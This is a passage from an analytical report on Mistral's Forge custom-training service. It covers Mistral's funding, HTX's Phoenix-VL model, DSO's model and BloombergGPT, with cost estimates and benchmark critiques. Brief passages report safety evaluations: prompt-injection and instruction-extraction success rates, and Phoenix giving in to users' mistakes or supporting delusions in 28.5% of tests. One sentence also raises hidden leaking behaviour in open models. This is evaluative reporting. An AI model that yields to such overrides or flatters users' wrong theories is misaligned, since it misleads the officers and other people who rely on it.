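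This kind of business is hard to expand quickly because each new project needs more researchers, whom Mistral also needs for its own models. The bank's lending rules will keep changing after the scientist leaves, so it needs its own staff to retrain and test the model. A scientist whose employer sells training is not the ideal person to decide whether retrieval would be enough, so the bank should compare the two itself before it signs a contract.

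### Revenue, funding and Mistral Compute

In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, on the expectation that companies will pay for this sort of work. ASML led the round with €1.3 billion, which gave it a stake of about 11%. ASML is also one of Forge's first partners, so its partnership is weaker evidence of demand than an unconnected company's would be.

A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung (Euronews, *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round*, 2026). LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d’euros pour étendre sa « couche d’IA souveraine »* (2026) quotes Mistral calling it the largest equity fundraising ever by a European technology company. The deal valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to Rochefort's *La pépite tricolore Mistral AI boucle la plus grosse levée de fonds* (2026).

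Around the time of Forge's launch, Mensch said that Mistral was on track to pass $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2026. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's income from continuing contracts by twelve, so Mistral could reach it in December without having earned $1 billion during the year. In February 2026, Mensch had told the Financial Times that the annualised rate was above $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Getting from $400 million to $1 billion by the end of December requires growth of nearly 10% a month, well below the 28% a month of the previous year.

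Mistral hasn't said how much of its revenue comes from Forge. Yearly platform licences would count towards the target, but a scientist's three-month project normally would not. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) says that Mistral focuses mainly on large companies and that a stock-market listing is one of its goals. If Mistral lists, investors would probably want to know how much of its income comes from software and how much from consulting.

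Mistral also earns money by renting out dedicated computing infrastructure through Mistral Compute, a service it announced in June 2025. Forge customers without suitable processors can train their models there. Data centres cost a great deal before they bring in any revenue, which helps explain the size of Mistral's fundraising. Mistral can also use this capacity for its own models. Stock told Nolan that the cluster behind Large 4 has a capacity of 10 megawatts, "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

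### Forge as part of "sovereign AI"

At launch, Salamanca presented Forge mainly as a way to gain an edge over competitors. Mistral now markets it as part of "sovereign AI", by which it means AI that a customer can own, run and change without depending on a foreign supplier. In its October post, Mistral calls Large 4 "a trusted foundation for Sovereign AI" and says the company is "defining the sovereign AI category".

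Recent events have made the idea easier to sell. Nolan recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. Nobody can withdraw weights a company has already downloaded. Stock said customers in regulated industries, such as finance and healthcare, ask above all for "business continuity".

The sovereignty argument is strong for open-weight models but weaker for Forge. A bank that fears losing access to a model can download Small 4 and run it with retrieval, without training anything. Sovereignty is a reason to buy Forge only if the bank needs a custom model anyway. In that case, the bank could keep running a model trained from open weights after a supplier cut it off, whereas it could lose a fine-tuned version of a closed model.

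Stock also questioned whether companies can trust Chinese open models, which might face export controls or contain hidden behaviour that leaks company secrets. Export controls can't remove weights a company already has, but they could stop it from getting the next version. Running a model on an air-gapped computer makes leaks much harder, but a tampered model could still write insecure code. Mistral hosts GLM and DeepSeek models for its own customers, so it evidently doesn't think the risk rules them out. Mistral's own independence is also limited, because it trained Large 4 on processors from Nvidia, an American company.

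## HTX: a 123-billion-parameter model for Singapore's public safety agencies

HTX, one of Forge's six launch partners, develops technology for Singapore's Home Team, which includes the police, the civil defence force, the prison service and the immigration authority. HTX and Mistral have built Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, a 123-billion-parameter model that takes text and images as input and produces text. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray et al., 2026) describes the data, training stages and test results in unusual detail for a customer project. The core team had 19 people from HTX and eight from Mistral.

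### A partnership older than Forge

HTX and Mistral started training models together in March 2025, a year before Forge launched, according to Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026). The page now lists Forge among the resources used to build Phoenix, along with Mistral's Studio platform and Mistral staff embedded at HTX. Phoenix is therefore good evidence of what Mistral's methods and researchers can do, but weaker evidence of how well the packaged product would work for a new customer.

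In May 2025, HTX (2025) announced a contract with Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral was to contribute training expertise, while Microsoft provided the platform and helped HTX fine-tune a small Microsoft model. HTX wrote that it was gaining the ability to train models "from scratch". In the same announcement, Mensch described Phoenix as "continually pre-trained", which is accurate because Phoenix 1.0 Small, a text-only model with 24 billion parameters, and Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium both started from Mistral's weights.

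HTX and Mistral expanded their agreement in November 2025 with a memorandum covering robots, video analysis, cybersecurity and fire safety (Lim, 2025, *HTX expands partnership with Mistral AI*). At a trade show in Singapore in April 2026, HTX unveiled Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium and signed a broader master agreement with Mistral (HTX, 2026).

In November 2026, Mistral made Singapore its Asia-Pacific headquarters. It plans to employ more than 200 people in the region in 2027, and the office will build custom models for governments and industrial companies, according to 凤凰网's *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026). Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, said a customer needs a model, software to turn it into applications, and engineers who work on site, and that Chinese suppliers usually lack at least one of these (Ang, *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore,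 betting on ‘sovereign AI’*, 2026). Mistral provided all three to HTX, so it would like to sell more projects like Phoenix.

### Why HTX wanted the knowledge in the weights

HTX's early argument for having its own models was that models on the market probably wouldn't understand the Home Team's jargon and processes, so a firefighter with a question specific to Singapore would be unlikely to get a useful answer (Giam, 2025, in *HTXplains*). The main argument for Phoenix-VL is that HTX runs it on air-gapped computers without web search. Mistral AI concludes that critical knowledge therefore has to be "baked into the model weights".

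That conclusion doesn't follow, because the search index that RAG needs can sit on the same isolated computers as the model. HTX could copy Singapore's laws and the police manuals onto its own servers and bring in updates on a drive. The Phoenix team collected official documents from public databases to write training questions about them, and an index could have used the same documents.

Giam (2026), in *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, describes a model designed to work without RAG and says this makes its answers more accurate and reliable, but gives no comparison. Ray and colleagues argue more cautiously that a model needs accurate knowledge of its own even when it has retrieval, because this reduces the risk of made-up answers. This is plausible, since a model that knows the Home Team's abbreviations can write better search queries and is more likely to notice when a passage is irrelevant.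 Text search also helps little with a photograph if the model can't name what is in it.

HTX had other ways to run AI in isolation. In May 2025, it agreed to adopt an air-gapped version of Google's cloud, explore generative AI tools for it and work with Google on fine-tuning Google's models (HTX, 2025). *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact* (Giam, 2026) explains that HTX still uses commercial clouds for less sensitive work. It also gives a better reason for Phoenix, which is that HTX doesn't want outside companies to develop, host or manage the AI it uses on law-enforcement data. Ray and colleagues add that the project was meant to teach HTX's staff how to train models. Phoenix doesn't have to outperform retrieval to meet either aim.

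### The training recipe

The team started from the base checkpoint of Mistral Medium 3.1 and trained it in five stages.

| Stage | Tokens | Share of total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 1,000 billion | 77.3% | Regional languages and Singapore knowledge |
| Long-context extension | 250 billion | 19.3% | Reading much longer texts |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16 billion | 1.2% | Behaving as an assistant |
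| Singapore domain training | 22 billion | 1.7% | Local law, policy, culture and scenes |
| Online DPO | 5 billion | 0.4% | Matching people's preferences |

**Continued pretraining** used a mixture of text and images in which 53% of the tokens were multilingual, across 12 languages. A trillion tokens is about 140 times what the bank in the earlier examples could get from ten million pages, so little of the corpus can have been the Home Team's own material. Most of it must have come from general sources such as web pages. The developers used classifiers to rate the quality of documents, kept the best, and removed duplicates and explicit material.

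To limit catastrophic forgetting, the team mixed in replay data from the original pretraining set. It also favoured sources that the base checkpoint had not seen. Both steps require knowing what the original developer trained on, so Mistral's involvement gave HTX an advantage. A company that downloads an open-weight model usually has to use general text that is probably similar to the original data, because developers rarely publish their training data.

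The team then adjusted how often the model trained on each source. By default, it went through each source about once. The team reduced the share of broad web crawls and repeated, or up-sampled, Singapore's legislation up to four times, with even more repetition for some highly specialised material. If the legislation came to 50 million tokens, one pass would make up 0.005% of a trillion-token run, and four passes still only 0.02%. The extra passes help the model learn the text and also make word-for-word memorisation more likely, which would be a defect with personal files but is roughly what HTX wanted with statutes.

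At the end of this stage, the team merged several late checkpoints by averaging their weights. If one weight is 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51 in three successive checkpoints, the merged model uses 0.50. The last few batches of training text leave some noise in each checkpoint, and averaging cancels part of it. This works here because the checkpoints come from the same run and have similar weights. The team tried several combinations and chose between them based on test results.

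**Long-context extension** came next because the model had trained on its first trillion tokens in passages of only 4,096 tokens, which take less compute to train on. The team used YaRN, which rescales the signals a model uses to track each token's position, to raise the limit to 131,072 tokens, 32 times the original length. It also included short passages so that the model would not get worse at them.

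**Supervised fine-tuning** updated all the language model's weights rather than training a small LoRA adapter. It used about 15 billion tokens of conversations, summaries and questions about sets of documents, plus replay data. Training counted only errors in the assistant's answers, so the model did not learn to imitate users' questions.

The model also learned from Mistral Large 3, a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters. In this form of distillation, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for each next token as well as the training answers. A loss of this kind typically looks like this:

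loss = (1 − α) × error on the correct token + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

Suppose the next word in the training answer is "inspector", and the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% to "inspector", 30% to "officer" and 5% to "sergeant". The first term rewards only "inspector", while the second also trains the model to treat "officer" as a reasonable choice, so it learns more from each example. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms, but Ray and colleagues don't give its value.

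**Singapore domain training** added the most specialised material. Automatic captioning tools described pictures too generally, so HTX had people in Singapore rewrite the captions using local knowledge and web searches. An annotator would change "fire engine" to "Electric Pump Ladder", or "playground" to "Toa Payoh Dragon Playground". The annotators followed a written guide, and the team compared their captions for consistency.

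For the text, software retrieved official documents, and leading language models wrote questions and answers based only on those documents. The Forge product page describes this method of producing synthetic data. A filter then discarded any answer that departed from the source, to guard against invented facts.

The team trained the model on this material in two steps. In the first, 30% of the data was images with text, and the team trained the part of the model that processes images along with the rest. In the second, the team froze that part and used only text. Both steps included replay data.

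**Online DPO** (ODPO) used the loop of fresh answers and judgements described earlier. The judge gave a probability rather than just a verdict, so a 55% preference changed the model much less than a 95% one. One aim was to stop the model from generating text endlessly. After this stage it still did so in 3.8% of cases, which is a lot for a tool in daily use. The team ended the stage early because the scores had stopped improving.

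### The cost of training and running Phoenix

Ray and colleagues give no cost, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. They list active parameters for the mixture-of-experts models they compare with and none for Phoenix, so Phoenix appears to be a dense model. By the earlier rule of six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 123 billion × 1,293 billion ≈ 9.5 × 10^23 operations

The team did its continued pretraining on Nvidia GB200 processors and most of its post-training on older H100s. SemiAnalysis puts the GB200's top speed at 2,500 trillion operations per second for each processor, at the 16-bit precision common in training. (NVIDIA lists twice that, but its figure appears to count a shortcut for weights that are zero, which ordinary training doesn't use.) Real training runs reach only part of the top speed. The following estimate assumes:

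- 40% of top speed on the GB200s, or 1,000 trillion useful operations per second
- 400 trillion useful operations per second on the H100s
- GB200s for the first two stages and H100s for the other three
- $3 per processor-hour, as in the earlier examples

The first two stages then take about 256,000 processor-hours and the last three about 22,000, for a total cost of around $830,000. A cluster of 256 GB200s would need six weeks to do its share. If the efficiency were half as high and the price twice as high, the total cost would be $3.3 million.

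The true figure is probably above the lower estimate. The six-operations rule leaves out the work of relating distant tokens to each other, which is considerable in passages of 131,072 tokens. The estimate also excludes running the teacher model, generating synthetic data, trial runs and restarts after hardware failures, which the team says happened a few times.

Even so, computing was probably not the largest expense. If each of the 27 core contributors cost $200,000 a year, a year of their work would cost $5.4 million, before the annotators' pay. HTX can afford this because it has an AI budget that few companies have. Singapore's digital minister said in a speech, *Launch of AI TechXplore* (Teo, 2025), that the agency had set aside S$400 million (very roughly US$300 million) for AI projects and planned to employ 500 AI staff.

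A smaller project can provide some of the same capabilities. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B by training it on over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian languages, Computer Weekly reports. By the same rule, that took about a fiftieth of the operations, and the result runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Unlike Phoenix, it wasn't trained on Home Team terminology, so it is not a full substitute.

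It is unclear who owns the GB200 cluster. Ray and colleagues call it "on-premises" without saying whose premises. *The NGINE behind HTX's AI ambitions* (Chew, 2025) reports that HTX's own system, NGINE, opened in August 2025 with B200s, a related Nvidia product. HTX may have added GB200s later, or Mistral may have provided them. Ownership matters to any customer that wants to know where its data goes during training.

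Phoenix also needs a lot of hardware to run. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 246 gigabytes, which is more than a single B200 GPU can hold, so the team tested it on two, four and eight GPUs.

| Set-up | Simultaneous users | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two B200s | 128 | about 22 | nearly 660,000 |
| Four B200s | 64 | 45 | about 330,000 |
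| Eight B200s | 4 to 8 | over 90 | under 50,000 |

The team wanted at least 40 tokens per second for each user, so it chose four processors and plans to start another copy of the model whenever a copy has more than 64 simultaneous users. At full load, a four-processor server generates about 10 million tokens an hour. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs $1.16 per million tokens, about twice Mistral's launch price for output from Small 4. At a tenth of full load, the cost would be nearly $12 per million tokens. The rival Qwen 3.5 model has about the same total size but uses only 10 billion parameters per token, so it needs roughly a twelfth of the computation.

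Early use seems to have been light. By early June 2026, about six weeks after launch, Phoenix had processed "millions of tokens" in Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot, according to Giam. For comparison, one server could generate several million tokens in an hour. Software developers at the Home Team had also sent the model thousands of requests. HTX's chief AI officer says the partnership has greatly improved officers' productivity, but neither HTX nor Mistral has published a measurement of this for Phoenix.

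### Scores on Singapore knowledge

The team wrote four tests of local knowledge. SG-Multimodal consists of questions about pictures of Singapore, SG-Gov covers the policies and functions of the country's 16 ministries, SG-Legal covers legislation, and HT-Lexicon covers the Home Team's terms and operations. Every model got one attempt per question, with no worked examples and no web search. The table shows Phoenix's scores before and after the Singapore domain training, alongside the score of the best rival on each test.

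| Test | Phoenix before domain training | Final Phoenix | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG-Multimodal | 72.1% | 75.1% | 67.2% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| SG-Gov | 83.7% | 92.7% | 80.1% (Qwen 3.5) |
| SG-Legal | 76.7% | 86.4% | 61.4% (Qwen 3.5) |
| HT-Lexicon | 85.0% | 90.8% | 88.9% (Nemotron 3 Super) |

Without documents to consult, Phoenix scores about 25 percentage points higher on the law questions than its best rival. It also has a clear lead on the ministries and is ahead in all 16.

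Phoenix's result on HT-Lexicon is much less impressive, although this test is the closest to HTX's own work. Nemotron 3 Super, a general model from Nvidia, comes within two points of Phoenix overall. Nemotron scores slightly higher than Phoenix on questions about the police, and on questions about the prison service, Nemotron and two Qwen models get about 90% while Phoenix gets 87.3%. If general models can answer nine in ten of these questions, most of the answers are probably public. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well Phoenix learned information that only the Home Team has, which is the main thing a custom model is supposed to add.

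After a trillion tokens of continued pretraining, Phoenix still trailed both Nemotron and Qwen 3.5 on HT-Lexicon. Domain training on another 22 billion tokens put it ahead and cut its errors by 55% on SG-Gov and 42% on SG-Legal, using less than 2% of the total computation up to that point. This should encourage companies with limited budgets, since much of the improvement seems to have come from carefully prepared questions and answers.

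It is unknown whether they would have worked as well without the earlier stages. Ray and colleagues credit continued pretraining for Phoenix's strong scores before domain training, but they don't report how the original Mistral Medium 3.1 does on the four tests. If it had scored 75% on SG-Legal, the first trillion tokens would have added almost nothing there, whereas if it had scored 55%, they would have added more than the domain training did. Running the original model through the tests would take little compute and would show how much continued pretraining, the most expensive stage, improved the scores.

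HTX and Mistral also developed HT-Lexicon together, as Lim notes, so the people who trained the model helped to write the test. They removed pretraining passages that shared strings of words with the tests. This prevents direct copying, but a synthetic training question can cover the same fact as a test question in different words. Learning those facts is legitimate for a model meant to memorise the law, but the scores partly reflect how well the team's training questions matched its test questions. Officers' real questions may match the training questions less closely.

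General models are also getting better at these tests without special training. On SG-Gov, Llama 4 Maverick scores 72%, while Qwen 3.5 scores 80% with less than a third of Maverick's parameters. Phoenix still has a comfortable lead, but HTX would have to repeat most of the training to benefit from a stronger base model.

### How much general ability survived

The team claims "minimal degradation" of general ability. The best test of this claim, a comparison with Mistral Medium 3.1, appears only in an appendix. It uses the checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, before the last two training stages.

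| Test | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Phoenix after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Knowledge questions in Indonesian | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench, five attempts) | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| English–Tamil translation (BLEU) | 27.7 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 73.8% | 66.1% |
| Following detailed instructions (Collie) | 45.8% | 42.2% |

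BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a gain of nine points is very large. Translation to and from Hindi, Japanese and other languages also improved. The loss of nearly eight points on MathVista is the main sign of forgetting. The team suspects the mixture of fine-tuning data caused it. Online DPO later raised the Collie score to 47.5%, slightly above the original model's.

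This is good evidence that replay data worked while the model trained on a trillion tokens of new text. It's weaker evidence about the final model, because the domain training came afterwards and the team never repeated the full comparison. Its scores for the final model come from different test settings, so they can't replace that comparison.

Compared with models of similar size, the final Phoenix is strong in languages and mediocre at most other things. It has the best reading scores of the five models compared in Malay (92.7%) and Tamil (84.5%), and nearly ties with Qwen 3.5 in English and Chinese. But Qwen 3.5 beats it on all 12 general tests, which cover images, knowledge, mathematics and coding. Phoenix scores 50% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with Qwen's 96%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scores 59%, the lowest of the five, compared with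 Qwen's 87%.

Phoenix may have inherited most of these gaps from Mistral Medium 3.1 rather than acquired them in the Singapore training, but the cause doesn't affect which model HTX should use. Phoenix is the better choice for an officer translating a Tamil statement, while someone analysing complicated accounts would probably do better with Qwen. Ray and colleagues call Phoenix "globally competitive", which is too generous for mathematics and science.

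### Behaviour and safety tests

HTX wanted the model to be accurate about Singapore and also to follow its rules. The team wrote a policy document with the people responsible for the relevant areas, generated test conversations from it, and scored the model's answers using both fixed rules and another language model.

One test measures knowledge of Home Team procedures by looking for expected keywords. Half the score depends on how many of them appear and half on whether they come in the right order. If a procedure has five steps and the model names four but swaps two of them, it gets 0.8 for presence and 0.6 for order, or 0.7 overall.

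Another asks the model to recite legislation word for word. Ray and colleagues explain that even a small paraphrase can change a law's meaning. Their published score, however, ignores word order and counts each different word once. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that occur in the real text, with recall R, the share of the real text's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

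In an invented example, the rule is "an officer may arrest a person without a warrant" and the model writes "an officer may not arrest a person without a warrant". The answer contains all eight distinct words in the rule and one extra, so P is 8/9, R is 1 and F1 is 0.94, even though it means the opposite. The team defines a stricter score that counts every inserted, missing or changed word, and uses it in later training, but doesn't publish the results.

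Phoenix scores 0.619 even on the lenient measure. The team says this is well above comparable open models. It is still far too low for anyone who needs the exact wording, which a search index would return.

The team also tested whether Phoenix admits when it can't answer. They used both ordinary questions and ones it had no way to answer, such as those about a current price or the contents of a private database. Phoenix declined 73.6% of the unanswerable questions and answered the other 26.4%. These results contradict Giam's claim that the model says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure.

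A combined "honesty" score averages the share of correct refusals with the share of ordinary questions the model did not refuse. With correct refusals at 73.6%, the score can be at most 0.868. The reported value is 0.869, a small discrepancy that may come from rounding or averaging. A score this close to the maximum implies that Phoenix refused almost no ordinary questions. Ray and colleagues write that a made-up answer is worse than a refusal in HTX's work, so the model could reasonably refuse more often.

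Phoenix did better on some other tests. It refused 97.6% of harmful requests involving images, including those in which the user claimed official authority, applied emotional pressure or described a realistic local operation. Attempts to override its instructions with hidden text succeeded 6% of the time, and attempts to make it reveal those instructions succeeded 8% of the time. It was more vulnerable to ordinary persuasion, giving in to a user's mistake or supporting a delusion in 28.5% of tests. It could therefore reinforce an investigator's wrong theory of a case. HTX sensibly tells officers to treat the model's output as a draft and leave decisions to people.

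### The missing comparison with retrieval

Ray and colleagues report no test in which Phoenix or any rival could search documents. Their comparison shows that Phoenix has more knowledge about Singapore in its weights than other models do. The realistic alternative to putting that knowledge in the weights is a general model with a local index, so HTX would need to compare Phoenix with such a system to decide whether it had to do so.

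In the published scores, Qwen 3.5 gets 38.6% of the SG-Legal questions wrong and trails Phoenix by 25 points. Retrieval would have to fix 65% of those errors, without causing new ones, for Qwen 3.5 to match Phoenix. On SG-Gov, it would have to fix 63% of Qwen 3.5's errors. On HT-Lexicon, it would have to fix only 17% of Nemotron's.

Those targets look reachable for law, since the team wrote SG-Legal directly from legislation and the answers are in documents that HTX can store. They are harder to reach for pictures, because a general model that recognizes only "a playground" wouldn't search for the Toa Payoh Dragon Playground. The human captions may therefore have added information that a text index couldn't.

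HTX could run this experiment on its existing servers by giving Phoenix and Qwen 3.5 the same questions, with and without the same index. Some questions would cover laws that changed after Phoenix's training. The result for Phoenix with the index might well be the most useful. Phoenix has a long context window, and its fine-tuning included questions about sets of documents, so it should be able to use retrieved text. HTX would then have both a model that knows Home Team terms and the exact wording of the current law.

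## DSO and Bloomberg: training a model from scratch

HTX built Phoenix on Mistral's weights, but DSO, the Singaporean defence laboratory, wanted to be able to train models from scratch. Bloomberg, the American financial data company, trained BloombergGPT this way and announced it in March 2023. It has published far more about the experience than DSO has.

### DSO's mixture-of-experts model

DSO had been pretraining its own language models for years before it worked with Mistral, but it had not yet trained an MoE model at scale, which Mistral had already done and put into use. Hai Leong Chieu, who leads DSO's language-model research, told Mistral AI that published research "often lags behind what actually works in practice", so DSO was also paying for methods it couldn't read about. Chieu wants AI that customers can run on their own premises and that keeps working whatever happens to a vendor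 or a supply chain. An existing open-weight model would also run on customers' premises, so learning to train MoE models at scale was the better reason to train a new one.

The partners planned from the start to adapt Mistral's existing models and create an MoE model, for work such as mission planning, according to *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025). They built the MoE model with the Mistral tools that later became part of Forge. The training data included language data that DSO obtained through AI Singapore. Neither partner has said whether they trained the model on any military documents. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter says users retrieve relevant information with the models, so some of the defence knowledge may be stored in a search index rather than in the weights.

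Neither partner says whether the joint model started from random weights, though training from scratch is DSO's general strategy. The original plan listed the MoE model separately from the adapted Mistral models, and Mistral (2026) refers to "new" MoE models, so this one probably did start from random weights. However, engineers can also make an MoE model from a dense one by copying some of its layers into several experts and training further.

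Mistral reports that the model had "leading performance in its class" on Southeast Asian language benchmarks and met DSO's threshold for operational use. It doesn't identify the benchmarks or competing models, or give the scores. The number of parameters, the amount of training text, the hardware and the cost are also not public, so nobody outside the project can check whether the model was worth building. AI Singapore's open models would be a useful comparison because they cover the same languages and are free to download.

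DSO and Mistral have since begun a second phase, on small reasoning models that can run on autonomous systems in the field. The Defence Science and Technology Agency, a separate Singaporean body, also has projects with Mistral on AI agents and drone navigation, according to FCC Singapore's *DSTA and MISTRAL expand collaboration to develop AI agents*.

### How Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT

BloombergGPT is a dense model with 50.6 billion parameters. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) state in *BloombergGPT* that they set its starting weights at random. They collected 709 billion tokens of text, about half of it financial.

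| Source | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial web pages | 297.8 | 42.0% |
| News from other publishers | 37.6 | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14.5 | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 8.6 | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 4.9 | 0.7% |
| General public text | 345.4 | 48.7% |

Bloomberg's own writing makes up less than 1% of BloombergGPT's training data. Most of the financial text came from websites that Bloomberg had selected over the years. That selection is valuable, but a competitor could crawl many of the same sites.

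The final run used 512 Nvidia A100 processors for about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 processor-hours. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million. The run took 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of the earlier estimate for Phoenix. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives only 1.7 × 10^23, because it leaves out the calculations that the team repeated to save memory.

The team had a budget of 1.3 million processor-hours and reserved about 30% of it for failures. In the first attempt, the team trained the model on the financial documents in date order so that newer facts would override older ones, but the model stopped improving after about a week. The second attempt became unstable, and four fixes failed. The third ran smoothly for 42 days before progress stalled again, and the team stopped with 20% of the text unused. At the price of about $4 an hour implied by FinGPT,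 the whole budget would have cost $5.3 million.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open models of the time: GPT-NeoX, OPT and the much larger BLOOM (176 billion parameters). On five public financial tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, ahead of BLOOM at 54.4. It also scored highest at linking companies to their stock symbols, with 64.8 against 58.8 for second-placed OPT. BLOOM was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in Bloomberg's own documents.

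The most striking gap was on Bloomberg's internal test of whether a news story would raise or lower investors' confidence in a company. BloombergGPT scored 79.6, while the other models scored between 14 and 21. Random guessing among the three labels would score at least 33, so the other models probably misunderstood the task or kept giving the same label. A few days of fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

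The team also never trained the same model on general text alone, so the comparison can't show how much the financial data contributed. BloombergGPT was trained on more text than any of the three rival models. Its general knowledge was respectable for an open model of its time, but it scored 39% on MMLU, below GPT-3's 44%. Mistral Medium 3.1, the model that HTX started from, scores 86%.

### How general models overtook it

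OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg announced its model. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports how GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT scored on the five public tests. The last row of the table shows accuracy, and the others show F1 scores.

| Test | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 |
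| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in loan and other agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Calculations from company earnings reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 had the best score on four of the five tests without special training in finance. Its 33-point lead on earnings reports matters most, because that test requires a model to combine figures from text and tables over several questions. Human experts scored 89% on that test.

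Li and colleagues had to copy BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, since outsiders can't use the model. Some of their test sets also contained slightly different examples from Bloomberg's. That could affect the four-point gap on headlines but would hardly matter for a gap of 33 points. A bigger complication is that GPT-4 had been through extensive post-training, while BloombergGPT was a base model. GPT-4 was the better tool, but financial pretraining may still have been useful.

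BloombergGPT's one win is also in doubt. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025), a review that collects scores from other work, reports 83% for GPT-4 and 61% for BloombergGPT on the name-finding test. Li and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 57% on the same dataset, so the two GPT-4 results must come from different prompts or scoring rules.

Much smaller models did well on the narrow tasks. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 95% on the gold headlines, nine points above GPT-4. A simple statistical tagger trained on similar agreements scored 83% at finding names. A firm that has to sort a million headlines into fixed categories needs some labelled examples and a cheap model, and would gain little from a model with 50 billion parameters.

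In *Adapting Large Language Models to Domains via Reading Comprehension*, Cheng, Huang and Wei (2023) adapted an existing model with 7 billion parameters and got results competitive with the much larger BloombergGPT. They found that continued pretraining on raw documents taught the model about the field but badly damaged its ability to answer questions, so they added comprehension questions to each document and mixed in general instructions. *FinLoRA* (2025) reports that the open-source FinGPT project surpassed BloombergGPT using only LoRA on open models.

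### What Bloomberg uses now

Wayne Barlow, who runs Bloomberg's Terminal products, told A-Team Insight in April 2026 that BloombergGPT was a research model and is "not used at all in any of our products" (*Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap*). The Terminal, Bloomberg's main data service, now has a conversational assistant called ASKB. It became generally available in October, according to Bloomberg's *Die nächste Evolutionsstufe von ASKB* (2026).

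ASKB combines commercial models, open-weight models and smaller ones that Bloomberg trains itself. Shawn Edwards, Bloomberg's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that software sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it reliably. The models search Bloomberg's news, research and market data and link their answers to the sources, so ASKB is largely RAG. Bloomberg can also check automatically whether a number in a summary appears in the document cited as its source.

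Wu and colleagues showed that BloombergGPT could turn an ordinary question into Bloomberg's query language after seeing three examples, one of the most useful abilities they demonstrated. According to Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), ASKB now supplies the query code with its data analysis, so generating that code evidently no longer depends on BloombergGPT.

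Retrieval suits a business whose facts change by the minute. BloombergGPT's financial training data ended in July 2022. In one example in the BloombergGPT paper, the model correctly named Greg Becker as head of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed the same month the paper came out.

Edwards attributes ASKB's quality to data and testing. Bloomberg took bond specialists, equity analysts and journalists away from their normal work to write tests and judge answers, which Edwards describes as a way of capturing their "tacit knowledge". Mistral proposes to put the same kind of knowledge into a model's weights. Bloomberg doesn't publish accuracy figures for ASKB, so its change of approach is good evidence of what the company found practical but doesn't show how much better the new system is.

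Bloomberg now also sells the data separately from the assistant. In September 2026, it launched a service that connects its licensed data to customers' own AI applications (Bloomberg, 2026).

### Why a company's own text is rarely enough

Wu and colleagues chose the size of their model with the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. These laws estimate how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. For the computation Bloomberg had available, the laws gave an optimum of 50 to 53 billion parameters and 1.1 to 1.2 trillion tokens, a little over 20 tokens per parameter. Bloomberg had only 709 billion tokens. It could have added more general text, but the team wanted at least half of the data to be financial.

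At 20 tokens per parameter, a collection of text supports a model of the following size:

| Text | Tokens | Matching model size |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's own writing, 2007–2022 | 4.9 billion | 245 million parameters |
| The example bank's ten million pages | 7 billion | 350 million |
| Bloomberg's whole financial collection | 363 billion | 18 billion |
| Bloomberg's full training set | 709 billion | 35 billion |

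The bank's entire archive would be enough text to train a model not much bigger than Timestral, Mistral's forecasting model. A model the size of BloombergGPT would need about 145 times as much. The bank could train on its documents more than once, but even if four passes were as good as four times the text, that would be enough for a model of only 1.4 billion parameters.

In practice the shortage is worse. The Chinchilla ratio makes the best use of a training budget, but developers now train small models on far more text than that because they are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A from-scratch run would therefore rely mostly on the same public text that other developers have already used.

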